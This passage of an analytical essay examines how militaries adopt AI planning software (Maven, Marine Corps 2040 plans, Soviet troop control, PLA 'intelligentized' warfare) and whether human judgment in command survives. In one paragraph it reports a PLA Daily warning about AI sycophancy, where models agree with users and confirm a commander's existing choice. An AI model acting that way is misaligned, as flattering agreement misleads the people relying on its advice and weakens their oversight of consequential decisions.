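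Several people share this work at Central Command, which ran the campaign. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), drawing on The Economist's Shashank Joshi, lists the steps. The commander asks for options. Intelligence officers build a database of thousands of possible targets and a list of places, such as schools, that nobody may strike. A specialist matches weapons to targets, a lawyer advises on the consequences, planners turn the database into a war plan, and the operations staff write the orders. Maven speeds up at least some of these steps. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads the command, said that AI helped his forces sift data and that humans would "always make final decisions" on what to shoot and when. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* pointed out that he did not name a system.

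The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites senior US officials as saying that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. Maven's performance is less clear because the Pentagon and Palantir declined to discuss it with Al-Monitor (2026).

Accounts differ on what Claude, Anthropic's language model, did in Maven. The Washington Post, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, reported from unnamed sources that Maven, "powered by Claude", had suggested hundreds of targets, located them and ranked them. Defense One describes Claude as an add-on that helps other parts of Maven work together and does not recommend targets. The Post's sources may have credited Claude with work that Maven's older programs did, but the public evidence doesn't settle whether they did.

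American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 342 a day, according to a White House count reported by the Arms Control Association. If approving each target takes an officer five minutes, three officers working ten-hour shifts can approve a day's targets. If each target needs two hours of checking against fresh images, the work takes 57 officers on twelve-hour shifts. Officers could have kept this pace with careful review or with almost none, and the published accounts don't give the number of reviewers or the time they spent.

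On the first day, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them students. According to Defense One, a preliminary Pentagon investigation found that the building had once belonged to the military base next door. It was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, and the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. Defense One concludes that Maven let the process run faster than people could check it. That is plausible, but the findings don't establish it. The faulty record was about ten years old, and a slow staff working from it could also have chosen the school. Still, speed leaves fewer chances to notice such a mistake. The case also shows a weakness in Cooper's assurance, because a person who makes the final decision from the same wrong record as the software adds no protection.

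The Carnegie Endowment's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* found that AI had greatly increased the speed and scale of the strikes but had brought no strategic success. Joshi similarly saw no "causal mechanism" linking the targets to the aims of the war. Neither point shows that the software failed at its assigned task, since nobody had used it to work out how bombing would change the Iranian government's behaviour. Mattis had doubted in 2008 that any staff could do that.

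### The Marine Corps plans for 2040

The U.S. Marine Corps' *Ground Combat Element 2040*, dated July 2026 and released on 26 August, tries to combine the new equipment with the old doctrine. It is an investment plan for the Corps' ground forces, so it guides budgets, not command decisions. Its first design principle is that maneuver warfare remains the Corps' philosophy, and its second is that technology "enhances but never replaces human judgment". It repeats the warning in *Warfighting* against relying on technology too much or using it too little.

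The timetable has three periods. Until 2030, the Corps will concentrate on drones and on preparing for later investments. From 2031 to 2035, it plans to use AI to streamline headquarters and speed up decisions. From 2036 to 2040, it expects AI-enabled command and control to transform its ground forces, with small computers at the front helping units interpret what their sensors detect. It also wants AI for "automated target recognition, prioritization, and fire allocation", and it wants units ranging from robot-assisted to fully autonomous.

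The Marine Corps expects "autonomous mass" to replace Marines where forces first meet the enemy. A fully autonomous unit that comes under fire from a village has to choose whether to go around it, wait or shoot back, a choice a sergeant today would use judgment to make. Whether the plan keeps its promise therefore depends on what "replaces" means.

| Possible meaning of "never replaces human judgment" | Effect of the plans for 2036 to 2040 |
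|---|---|
| No machine does a task that now takes judgment | Breaks the promise, since software would rank targets |
| A person approves every important decision | Keeps it only where someone has time and a working link |
| A person sets the purpose and limits, and the machine decides within them | Keeps it, even with fully autonomous units |
| Marines stay able to decide without the machine | Keeps it if they go on training without the machine |

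A colonel could satisfy the third meaning just by telling the software to take a hill by noon without harming civilians and leaving the rest to it. This is close to Jensen and Kwon's idea of giving mission orders to machines, and it would leave very little judgment to the staff.

Lieutenant General Jay Bargeron, who is responsible for the plan, used both the second and fourth meanings when he spoke to reporters. DefenseScoop's *Marine Corps bets on techy, but human-centric ground warfare* quotes him as promising "always a human in the loop". He reasoned that an enemy will eventually jam or destroy the technology, after which everything depends on the answer to "what are the humans capable of?" That is a good reason to train Marines to fight without software, but a poor one for having them approve each decision while the software is working.

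The plan also weakens Bargeron's argument by calling for portable computers that can run AI locally when communications fail. Dead batteries, breakage or enemy fire could still shut the planner down, but jamming would only cut it off from distant sensors, as it would a human staff.

An officer who accepts 198 of 200 recommendations during a shift may have excellent software or may have stopped reading, so counting approvals won't show whether they are a formality. Trainers could test this by planting 20 recommendations with serious flaws. An officer who stopped 17 of them would be exercising judgment, while one who stopped only two would have let the software replace it, whatever the procedure said. With a test like this, the Corps could meet both its principle and its timetable under the second meaning, provided it slowed the machine whenever officers began to miss the flaws. If a fight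 moved too fast for anyone to read the recommendations, the Corps would have to give up either the approval or the speed.

Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel, told DefenseScoop that the principle reflects "the view today" and that he expects the Corps to revisit it every few years. James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, has already rejected it. In a paper that DefenseScoop cites, he predicts that autonomous systems will fight the decisive early engagements and that countries insisting on human control of them "will lose". He also calls war "always and everywhere a matter of mathematical attrition", which is nearly the opposite of what *Warfighting* says. His forecast is most convincing for engagements that last seconds, such as defence against a mass of drones. A division planning a river crossing for the next day has hours, so it can spare a few minutes for human review.

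### Doctrine notes and doctrine writers

The Army's doctrine note 1-26, *Employing Command and Control Nodes*, tells units to break up their headquarters. A service can publish such a note without revising a full manual. DVIDS, the Pentagon's media service, describes the note's subject as the move from one large, static command post to a network of small ones, with eight factors commanders must manage for the posts to survive. According to DefenseScoop's *Hiding in the spectrum*, the note calls the large posts of the Iraq and Afghanistan years "suicidal" against a modern enemy.

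The 4th Infantry Division tried dispersing its command posts in Colorado in May. A year earlier, it had fought from three large posts. This time its planners worked miles apart, using chat, video and shared drawings on a map. One major said the thought would have given him a heart attack eight months before. His post took about half an hour to set up or pack. Justin Lynch, an analyst at the Special Competitive Studies Project, objected that half an hour is little help if a drone can find and hit a post within seconds. DefenseScoop saw only one enemy drone in two days, so the exercise tested whether a scattered staff can work more than whether it would survive.

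This note may matter more to machine planning than any statement about AI. A staff that no longer works in one tent has to put its knowledge into shared files and messages, which software can read. But details that officers used to mention across a table may go unrecorded, and then neither the software nor the rest of the staff will have them.

The Air Force's note 25-1, from 2025, is about AI itself. The U.S. Air Force's *New artificial intelligence doctrine guides future warfighting* describes it as a basic guide to the technology's promise and risks that emphasizes teamwork between people and machines and responsible use in line with Pentagon policy. That policy has since changed. Hegseth's strategy ordered officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with it, under a heading that dismissed "Utopian Idealism" in responsible AI. Because the note ties responsible use to Pentagon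 policy, its requirements for airmen can change without the Air Force revising it.

The Army's doctrine writers have begun to use language models too. *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* (Stenson, 2026) describes a tool that searches hundreds of texts for a historical example, a job that could take a new author days. One writer asked a model to develop an idea, got three paragraphs back and kept one sentence. Richard Creed, who directs the office, set the rule that "Humans will review every line" that a model produces, but he added that reviewers must know their business. A model once based a test question on an outdated manual, and the mistake came to light only because the person writing the test was an expert.

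Creed's rule suits an office that takes years to write a manual. It would undo much of a fast planner's advantage, because people would face the same backlog of checking as with the 300 options per problem in DASH 2. The brigade at Fort Polk checked everything and still saved time, but its models drafted one order at a time, over hours.

### Smaller staffs and unchanged offices

Software that does a staff's work may reduce the number of officers a headquarters needs. CSIS cites an assessment that about 20 people using Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024 matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Because this compares exercises with a war, the true reduction in staff is probably less than a hundredfold.

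*The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) starts from the Air Force's DASH results and proposes a smaller staff with more expertise per officer. It would cut the part of a headquarters that produces information and largely keep the part that coordinates that information and is accountable for it. The change would begin with the running estimate, since software can update a fuel or casualty forecast continuously. The paper recommends that the Pentagon try the idea in one headquarters first.

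Their main worry is resilience. Suppose a headquarters has six sections, and each officer independently has a 10 per cent chance of dying or losing contact during a battle. With four officers in every section, the chance that at least one section loses everybody is about 0.06 per cent. With two it is 6 per cent, and with one it is 47 per cent. But people in the same tent don't face independent risks. If a missile has a 10 per cent chance of hitting a single large post, that is also the chance of losing all six sections at once. Twelve officers in twelve places may therefore be safer than twenty-four in one. This supports combining a smaller staff with the Army's dispersed posts, but not cutting a section to one person.

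A smaller staff also needs a supply of experts. Officers learn to recognize a bad estimate partly by preparing hundreds of estimates as captains, and software would take over that work. Officers would then find it harder to get the practice and prompt feedback that Kahneman and Klein give as conditions for trustworthy intuition. A pilot headquarters would need to run for years to reveal this problem, because its first officers would have learned by preparing estimates themselves.

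Staff work inside the Pentagon has hardly changed. Canter (2026), a civilian planner there, finds in *Automating the Action Officer* that the officers who handle its daily business do much what their predecessors did in 1956: make charts, write papers, give briefings and get other offices to agree. More than a million people can evidently use a chatbot without their organizations changing how they route work.

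Canter divides a task into the requirement, its assignment to someone, analysis, the finished product and follow-through, and applies the scheme to one of his own failures. Days before leaving office, a deputy head of a department sent a memorandum ordering staff to merge several streams of reporting into a new decision tool. It named no contact, went to the wrong offices and reached Canter weeks late. The problem was new and needed original thought, the product depended on equipment that didn't exist, and nobody was assigned to oversee the result. Software could have sent the memorandum to the right desk on the first day, and Canter thinks it would do that better than people. But software could not have provided someone who wanted the tool and would take responsibility for it. He suspects that more automation would have made a bad idea look respectable.

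Canter gives organizational reasons for the slow pace. Agencies lack shared guidance on which steps to automate, their staffs lack training, and classified networks are hard to connect to new tools. He wants officers to frame a problem themselves before consulting a model, because otherwise they may be unable to explain their conclusions. He calls finishing a product "more art than science", but he means that papers have to suit their readers.

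### What held adoption back

The public record of 2026 contains no clear case of doctrine stopping or delaying a machine planner. Canter lists other obstacles, but the year's largest dispute was over a contract, and it disrupted the Pentagon's plans more than any doctrine manual did. Hegseth's strategy required suppliers to allow "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which made Claude, the language model then used in Maven, refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months, and Anthropic went to court. CSIS quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, admitting that the department had depended on one supplier and could not easily switch to another.

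The case that doctrine shaped the systems is stronger. Agent Network offers options and leaves the choice to a commander, as the manuals prescribe. But Defense One notes that Pentagon policy already requires people to select all targets, so the designers might have built the same thing even if no manual had called command an art. The brigade at Fort Polk is stronger evidence, because its captains cited the staff's doctrinal role when they explained why they kept models out of one step. Doctrine may also have had an unseen influence if officers who believed in it never asked for certain tools.

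In March, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a permanent budget program and called for AI-enabled decision-making to be "the cornerstone" of its strategy for joint command and control. The department then requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system in the 2027 budget. The next command doctrine will probably describe headquarters that already depend on such software.

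## Command as a science in Soviet and Chinese military thought

The belief that command is an art is weaker in the armies that Western forces have spent the most time preparing to fight. The Soviet Union taught its officers that war follows laws they could discover and use, and Russia inherited many of its methods. China's armed forces learned first from the Soviet Union and later from the United States, but their own tradition also gives the gifted commander a large role.

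### Norms, rulers and troop control

Soviet officers called the level of war between strategy and tactics "operational art", a term Western armies later borrowed. But they treated the theory of military art as a branch of military science, and they expected that science to produce rules a staff could apply. They used the term "troop control" for the whole cycle in which a commander and staff gather information, reach a decision, issue orders and check that units carry them out.

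Soviet staffs worked from norms, which were standard figures such as how many shells it takes to suppress an enemy position or how fast a regiment can advance. If the norm is 200 shells per hectare and the position covers 30 hectares, the staff needs 6,000 shells, which 120 guns each firing two rounds a minute can deliver in 25 minutes. A Soviet article that the CIA (1976) translated lists tables, graphs, special rulers and nomograms among the aids for these calculations. A nomogram is a printed chart on which an officer lays a straight edge across known values on two scales and reads the answer off a third.

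Norms suited an army of conscripts and recalled reservists. A tired officer could apply them, two staffs working apart would get the same answer, and a higher headquarters could predict how long its subordinates would take. The norms also made the army easier to predict for an enemy who had the same tables.

Nuclear weapons made these calculations more urgent. Another Soviet author, translated by the CIA (1976), argued that missiles and fast-moving troops had made the old methods of control too slow, and wanted to automate control at every level of command. The tools for automation came from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Soviet ideologists had denounced cybernetics in the early 1950s as a bourgeois pseudoscience, but by the 1960s it was respectable and the armed forces were among its most enthusiastic users.

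### A correlation of forces, worked through

The correlation of forces is a comparison of the two sides' strength, which Soviet staffs used to decide whether and where to attack. Counting divisions is misleading because they differ in size and equipment. *Determining the Balance of Forces in Ground Forces Large Units* (1976), a Soviet paper translated by the CIA, describes coefficients of commensurability, which express every kind of division in a common unit. The Soviet researchers modeled a meeting engagement, in which two forces run into each other on the move, and pitted a Soviet division against those of several enemy countries.

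In an example with invented coefficients, an army has three motorized rifle divisions worth 1.0 each and two tank divisions worth 1.2 each, or 5.4 in all. It faces three enemy divisions worth 1.2 each, or 3.6 in all, spread evenly along 60 kilometres of front. If the norm for a breakthrough is 3 to 1, the army is too weak to attack everywhere, but it can reach the norm on a sector 12 kilometres wide, where a fifth of the enemy's strength is deployed.

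| Sector | Own strength | Enemy strength | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole front, 60 km | 5.40 | 3.60 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Breakthrough sector, 12 km | 2.16 | 0.72 | 3 to 1 |
| Remaining 48 km | 3.24 | 2.88 | 1.1 to 1 |
| Breakthrough sector after one enemy division moves in | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.1 to 1 |

The first three rows show a commander how much the breakthrough weakens the rest of the front. The last row shows that if the defenders notice the build-up and move one division across, the advantage nearly disappears. They would then face odds of almost two to one elsewhere, but the attacking army could exploit that only if it could change its plan faster than they could move back.

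The coefficients can also be wrong. A tank division worth 1.2 in open country may be worth 0.8 in a forest, which would cut the overall ratio from 1.5 to about 1.3. Figures derived from a meeting engagement may not hold against troops who have had a week to dig in. The table also leaves out surprise, supply and morale.

One Soviet officer complained, in an article translated by the CIA, that the usual hand calculations made no allowance for enemy counteraction. The officer also wrote that an army's real capability depends partly on training, combat experience and morale. A critic in the CIA's *Determining the Balance of Forces and Means* objected that a proposed method did not give a commander enough to make a decision, because the commander could not learn from it where a force was weak, how to overcome an enemy's superiority, or which weapons would decide the fight.

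Clausewitz had made much the same complaints about Bülow's angle, but he concluded that commanders needed judgment. The Soviet critics seem to have wanted calculations that took more factors into account.

### The idea, the algorithm and the decision

In 1975 the US Air Force published *Decision making and automation, concept, algorithm, decision (Soviet view)* (Druzhinin and Kontorov, 1975), a translation of a 1972 Soviet book on automation and military decisions. The title suggests a division of labour in which a person supplies the concept, a computer runs the algorithm and the commander decides. An algorithm is a fixed sequence of steps, like those for working out march tables, ammunition needs and the ratios above.

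CADET later divided the work in much the same way. If this division depends on what someone can write down as a procedure, each new algorithm enlarges the computer's share, and nothing in principle reserves the rest for people. *Fundamentals of Troop Control in Combat*, an American (JPRS) translation of another Soviet book, has a chapter on reaching a combat decision, with one heading for the commander's logical methods of thinking and the next for mathematical methods and automation.

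The equipment fell well short of the theory. In Chernyshev, Sagaydak and colleagues (1976), Soviet officers commented on OPYT, a system for automating troop control with computers and radios the army already had. One warned that its Minsk-22 computer could not handle the information. Another thought it needed too much manual work for use in combat, and a third wanted more reliable communications. One welcomed it as a stopgap until a proper integrated system arrived, and the others partly agreed. In CIA's *Raising Troop Control* (1975), a marshal complained more generally that control equipment had not kept pace with the demands of modern war.

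According to the CIA's summary, all five comments on OPYT were about hardware, communications and speed. None included the objection CADET's developers faced in the 1990s, that planning is an art and so no program can do it. The sample is small and comes from a secret journal in which officers had reasons to support official policy. Still, the comments suggest that Soviet officers could resist a particular machine without having to defend a doctrine against machines in general.

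Russia has since rebuilt the system, starting with reforms in 2008 and adding a National Defense Management Center in December 2014. Jamestown Foundation's *The Revolution in Russian Military Decision-Making* calls the new system "barely recognizable" beside the old one. In February 2022, Russian forces advanced on Kyiv with a plan that assumed little resistance, and they withdrew from the area within about six weeks. The main mistake was a political judgment about Ukrainians' will to fight, a factor that a correlation of forces leaves out. The failure is therefore weak evidence about how well Russian staffs calculate.

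### Mao's commanders and the "five incapables"

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, and its officers study Mao Zedong's military writings. In lectures in 1938, Mao argued that commanders cannot win more than material conditions allow, but that skill decides what happens within those limits. He quoted an old Chinese saying that ingenuity in tactics depends on the mind of the person using them. Officers taught these ideas have no difficulty calling command an art.

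Kania (2025), in *Command Confrontation*, finds that the PLA's modern theory of command has traditionally drawn on the experience of American and other NATO forces to catch up with them. The PLA now regards AI, especially in command decisions, as a chance to challenge their dominance.

China's leaders have had more confidence in the theory than in the people who must apply it. Around 2015, the PLA began using the slogan "five incapables" to describe the faults of some commanders. According to Taipei Times (2023), these officers cannot judge a situation, understand higher authorities' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy forces or manage the unexpected. These skills cover most of what Western manuals mean by the art of command.

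The slogan does not measure how common the problem is. Blasko, a retired American officer who studies the PLA, points out that its self-criticisms refer to the failings of "some" leaders without giving numbers, and are partly meant to make units train harder. But there are visible reasons for the worry. China last fought a major war in 1979. *Building the Next Generation of Chinese Military Leaders* describes a period when officers bought senior posts, and careers so narrow that most officers spend decades in one branch. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, such officers would have had little chance to develop reliable intuition.

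### Intelligentized warfare

The PLA expects "informationized" warfare, which depends on networks and sensors, to be followed by "intelligentized" warfare, which depends on AI. *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (Iida, 2022) found that Chinese authors expected officers and AI to make command decisions together in such a war, each making up for the other's weaknesses.

Both FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) and the Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026) conclude that the PLA treats AI partly as a substitute for combat experience. Simulated battles are central to this. According to NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, they are meant to train people who have never fought and to supply data for an eventual "command brain". The PLA's researchers consider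 that system a distant prospect and list unreliable data and political risk among the obstacles.

In 2024, Chen reported in *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* that engineers at the Joint Operations College of China's National Defence University had built a "virtual commander" with supreme command in large computer war games. It copied the experience, habits and even the flaws of human commanders. According to ForkLog, the engineers also limited the size of its knowledge base so that it would forget things. They confined it to the laboratory because China forbids AI to lead its armed forces.

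The technical paper *Virtual commander's operational decision-making model based on thinking simulation* (Jia, Ming and Ge, 2025) describes a more ordinary purpose, which was to run joint campaign simulations without people. This was difficult because the simulated headquarters could not make sensible decisions. If a game with human players takes two days, a centre can play about 180 a year. A program that finished each game in ten minutes could play that many in 30 hours.

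The deliberate flaws serve that purpose, because an opponent that forgets and has favourite moves is a better stand-in for a human general. A designer who wanted the best possible plan would leave them out, so the project is poor evidence that China means to put a machine in command. Jia and colleagues based the program on naturalistic decision-making, the school of psychology to which Klein belongs. The Chinese engineers turned the line of research that the US Army cites on human intuition into a specification for software.

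### How much outsiders can tell

The South China Morning Post, which reported on the virtual commander, has exaggerated such a project before. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* examined the newspaper's story about a military AI linked to the Chinese company Baidu. The paper it was based on only discussed how someone might build such a system, and its "test" of Baidu's chatbot consisted of asking a question and printing the answer.

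Reports of a trial in the spring of 2026, in which a planning aid took part in a simulated amphibious landing alongside experienced commanders, need similar care. The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation* reported that the aid reached decisions 43 per cent faster than the commanders and was more than 90 per cent accurate in identifying relevant information. If the commanders took an hour, the aid took about 34 or 42 minutes, depending on what "43 per cent faster" means. Either gain is modest compared with those in the American DASH trials. Identifying relevant information is also a different skill from choosing a good plan. CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026) described the trial as a deployment in its headline.

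Most other open evidence concerns what Chinese officers want or recommend. RAND (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 journals with PLA ties. CSET's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), by Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul, draws on thousands of the PLA's published requests to suppliers. These sources show which ideas editors accepted and which products units wanted. Defense One has described Aiwu LLM+, a system from a laboratory at the People's Armed Police Engineering University that uses language models for planning tasks inside command systems. No PLA headquarters appears to have published error rates for this or any similar system, or a comparison with a human staff against an opponent free to choose its own moves.

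### Official statements in 2025 and 2026

Chinese leaders want more AI in the military. In July 2026, Xi Jinping, who heads both the party and the armed forces, told the PLA to "gradually build an intelligent military system", as Varma (2026) reported in *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*. A month later, a Major General Zhu, the head of the PLA's Army Engineering University, went further in the journal *China Military Science*, calling for algorithms to produce optimal plans and AI to automate decisions in real time, according to Сизов (2026), who summarized Bloomberg's report in Ukrainian in *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах*. In the same issue, another group of military scholars asked for algorithms that would help commanders form their own plans.

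The PLA's official newspaper, PLA Daily, takes a more cautious position that would fit easily into an American manual. The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025) reported that an article the newspaper published on the last day of 2024 held that AI should remain "a tool guided by human judgment". Daily Excelsior's *AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield, Chinese military warns its forces* reported its formula as "humans plan and AI executes", though the PLA Daily article also allowed machines to suggest actions. Taken literally, the formula is nearly the reverse of Agent Network, where the software drafts the options, and it also conflicts with General Zhu's proposal.

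Three weeks later, the paper ran a longer essay, *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, by Rong and Hu (2025) of the Joint Operations College, one of whom had designed the PLA's first large computer war-gaming system. They expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI on a par with human intelligence, to reduce miscalculation but also to create an "artificial intelligence fog", because people would not understand how it reached its conclusions. They placed the essence of war in human nature and wanted AI to stay under human control, though they acknowledged that weapons that must wait for a person's permission to fire will deter an enemy less.

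The tone has not changed since. In November, PLA Daily's *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* (2026), an article on uncertainty in command, argued that AI had hidden uncertainty in every link of the chain rather than removing it. In December, PLA Daily's *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战* (2026) credited algorithms with speed and pattern recognition but reserved value judgments and final responsibility for people. PLA Daily's *把握军事智能化发展时与势* (2026), published in October, took a different tone and opened with a remark by Friedrich Engels. He wrote that once technical advances have a military use, they force changes in how armies fight, often against the will of commanders, so a Marxist army can cite an authority on either side.

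Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, found that the newspaper's articles giving the commander the final decision over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. That was only a little faster than the growth in writing on AI and command in general, which roughly tripled over the same years. Lim found the articles by searching for phrases, and the newspaper publishes nothing without official approval, so the counts are good evidence of what the institution is willing to endorse publicly but not of what officers believe.

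### Party control and machine planning

Xi has removed many of the commanders whom the newspaper calls irreplaceable. In January 2026, the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two men at the top of the PLA with much operational experience. Lim writes that by August only two of the seven seats on the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the PLA, were still filled. Xi held one, and an officer who had spent his career in discipline inspection held the other.

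A leader in this position might well prefer a machine's plan. Bresnick and colleagues, quoted by Lim, suggest that the leadership may look to decision-support software to make up for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. Software has no faction and cannot take bribes, and the leadership can set its objectives directly. The case for delegation also depends on capable subordinates, so a government that doubts both their skill and their loyalty has less to lose by centralizing.

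Lim's main objection is that planning software would take in reports from officers who have watched their superiors disappear and so have a reason to report what the leadership wants to hear. Suppose a brigade with 600 vehicles reports that 90 per cent are fit to move, when the true figure is 60 per cent. A machine planner would send 540 vehicles to the river, and 360 would arrive. PLA Daily discusses both bad training data, at length, and false reporting, but Lim found no article connecting the purges to the data on which military AI depends.

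The objection also applies to human planners, who read the same reports, though an experienced planner may know which officers exaggerate. Software might help the leadership catch some of the lies by comparing a brigade's claims with its fuel use and orders for spare parts. Lim accepts that systems fed by cameras and other sensors are much less exposed to this problem. It is worst in planning and readiness, where a distrustful leader would most want help.

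Party control could also limit the PLA's use of machines in command. Unlike an American commander, a PLA commander shares authority with a political commissar, and a party committee makes the major decisions. A program that drafts plans for the committee to approve fits the party's rule that it "commands the gun" much better than one that moves troops on its own. The PLA will therefore probably use machines extensively for planning in high headquarters and be more reluctant to let them act without human approval at lower levels, although that limit will be harder to keep for drones that lose their radio links and can't receive orders.

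A person's approval may mean less in such an army than the newspaper implies. In June 2026, PLA Daily warned of AI sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users, which can confirm a choice that a commander has already made. It called this a "severe threat", according to Liu's *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*. The purges create the opposite danger, that a commander may approve a machine's plan despite having good reason to doubt it. An officer who loses after overruling an approved program will have to explain himself to an investigator, but he has an excuse if he followed it.

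## Whether the doctrine will bind, be reinterpreted or be rewritten

Western armed forces still teach that command is an art while buying planning software. If the software keeps improving, they can respond in four ways, each of which would leave different evidence. They can treat the doctrine as a limit on what machines may do. They can keep it but narrow the art to choosing purposes and stating intent. They can leave the text alone while commanders approve nearly everything the software recommends, or they can openly rewrite the doctrine.

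| Outcome | Evidence that it is happening |
|---|---|
| Doctrine binds | A service restricts a planner that beats its own staffs, and gives the commander's role as the reason |
| Doctrine narrows | Manuals define the art of command as setting purposes, and commanders often send plans back for missing the purpose |
| Approval becomes routine | Manuals stay the same, acceptance rates approach 100 per cent, and officers miss flaws that trainers have planted |
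| Doctrine changes openly | An approved manual lets software choose plans, or drops the statement that command is an art |

### What the law asks of a commander

Doctrine would bind most firmly if the law supported it. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, military commanders can be guilty of crimes committed by troops under their effective control if they knew, or in the circumstances should have known, about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The United States, Russia and China have not joined the court, but military tribunals have held commanders responsible on similar grounds since the trials after the Second World War.

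This rule is hard to apply to a machine planner, because it covers crimes by subordinates and a program cannot commit a crime. An honest planning mistake that kills civilians usually isn't a crime either. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions is more relevant. It requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to check that the target is a military one, and to take feasible precautions to spare civilians. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

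Neither rule requires a person to draft the plan. A commander who accepts a machine's plan has the same duties as one who accepts a staff's plan. Suppose tests have shown that a machine planner mistakes a civilian building for a military one in 2 per cent of its recommendations. A commander who knows this and approves 200 strikes without further checks should expect about four such mistakes, and would struggle to argue that nothing more was feasible. The duty could also be a reason to use a machine planner. If one reliably found ways to spare civilians that staffs had missed, a commander who refused to consult it might have to explain why.

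Writers disagree about whether machines leave a gap in responsibility. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that any such gap comes from deliberate or negligent choices by institutions, not from the technology. An essay in War on the Rocks points out that a person placed under a commander becomes answerable for their own actions, but a software agent doesn't, and concludes that commanders must own every authority and risk. The commander would then take the blame for a mistake whether or not they could have prevented it.

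The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional education, asked what standard applies when AI has written the recommendation and the commander has less than 90 seconds to act on it. It found no answer in published Australian doctrine. In that time a commander can read a short recommendation but cannot check the intelligence behind it. An institution that fields such a system has largely decided in advance how much checking is feasible, which supports the view that gaps in responsibility come from institutional choices.

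Governments may add new rules. On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He said he was worried about AI that improves itself without human direction, and Britain plans to seek an international agreement that covers human oversight during its 2027 presidency of the G20. The effect of such an agreement on a headquarters would depend on how it defined control, since a general who reads and signs a plan written by software might count as being in control. The claim about authority has firm legal support where it says that a person must answer for an attack, but the law does little to ensure that humans do the planning.

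### Schools, requirements and the case for human judgment

A service could also build the doctrine into its schools, staffs and software. Colleges could make officers plan by hand before they plan with a machine. A headquarters could keep enough planners to produce one course of action of its own. A contract could require the software to withhold its recommendation until the staff has recorded a view. Hochfellner (2026), in *Operational Art In The Digital Age*, similarly proposes that officers who plan campaigns use AI in simulated planning exercises, with compulsory pauses for reflection to counter automation bias.

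Requirements limit software only if someone enforces them. Hegseth's board can waive any requirement not set by statute, so Congress has more power here than the people who write manuals. According to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, both armed services committees' versions of the 2026 defence bill directed the department to adopt commercial AI and to set up frameworks and teams to oversee it. Such provisions could delay a bad planning system, but they would apply equally to payroll software and don't depend on whether command is an art.

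*Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (Johnson, 2022) makes a thorough case that AI cannot reliably complement human judgment in command, let alone replace it. It gives most weight to orientation, the step in Boyd's OODA loop in which people work out what their observations mean. Boyd held that orientation draws on inherited traits, culture, past experience and unfolding events, and that it shapes what a person notices. Johnson argues that machines lack this capacity, that data on war are sparse and often false, and that command also requires ethical leadership.

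Johnson also uses the sociologist Charles Perrow's work on accidents in systems that are both complex, so that nobody can foresee every failure, and tightly coupled, so that one failure quickly causes others. An organization can't easily combine the decisions by people close to the problem that complexity requires with the fast central response that tight coupling requires. For example, a planner might act on a wrong report and move fuel from one brigade to another, which changes two timetables and then the artillery plan. If all this happens within a minute, the mistake spreads before anyone can find it.

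The argument from orientation is weaker now than when it was made. Software has since complemented human planners in several trials, including the Air Force's, and a lifetime of experience can mislead a commander as well as inform one. The argument from Perrow is stronger because it applies even to excellent software. It supports deliberate pauses between linked decisions, but it does not show that a person must draft the plan.

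Gallitelli argues more moderately that armed forces should adapt their doctrine, organization and training so that AI remains a tool. He warns that a model may overfit, learning accidents of past cases as if they were general rules, and that officers may be unable to see how it reached its answer. Both warnings are sound, and an army can act on them through testing.

One of Gallitelli's examples, however, is awkward for his argument. He cites General Douglas Kinnard's study of the Vietnam War, which found that only 2 per cent of American commanders thought the enemy body count was a good measure of success. Nearly all had judged correctly, but the counting went on. Human judgment can limit a machine only if officers act on it and their superiors let them. Denzel (2026), in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not*, makes much the same point about headquarters that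 use AI, where he thinks the willingness to say no is scarcer than time.

### When the art shrinks to choosing a purpose

Reinterpretation has plenty of precedent. War on the Rocks describes how successive generations of American officers refined mission command as technology changed. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* quotes a 1990s prediction that mission command would die with the last non-digital company command. The doctrine survived, and in 2019 the Army changed its terms without giving up the idea.

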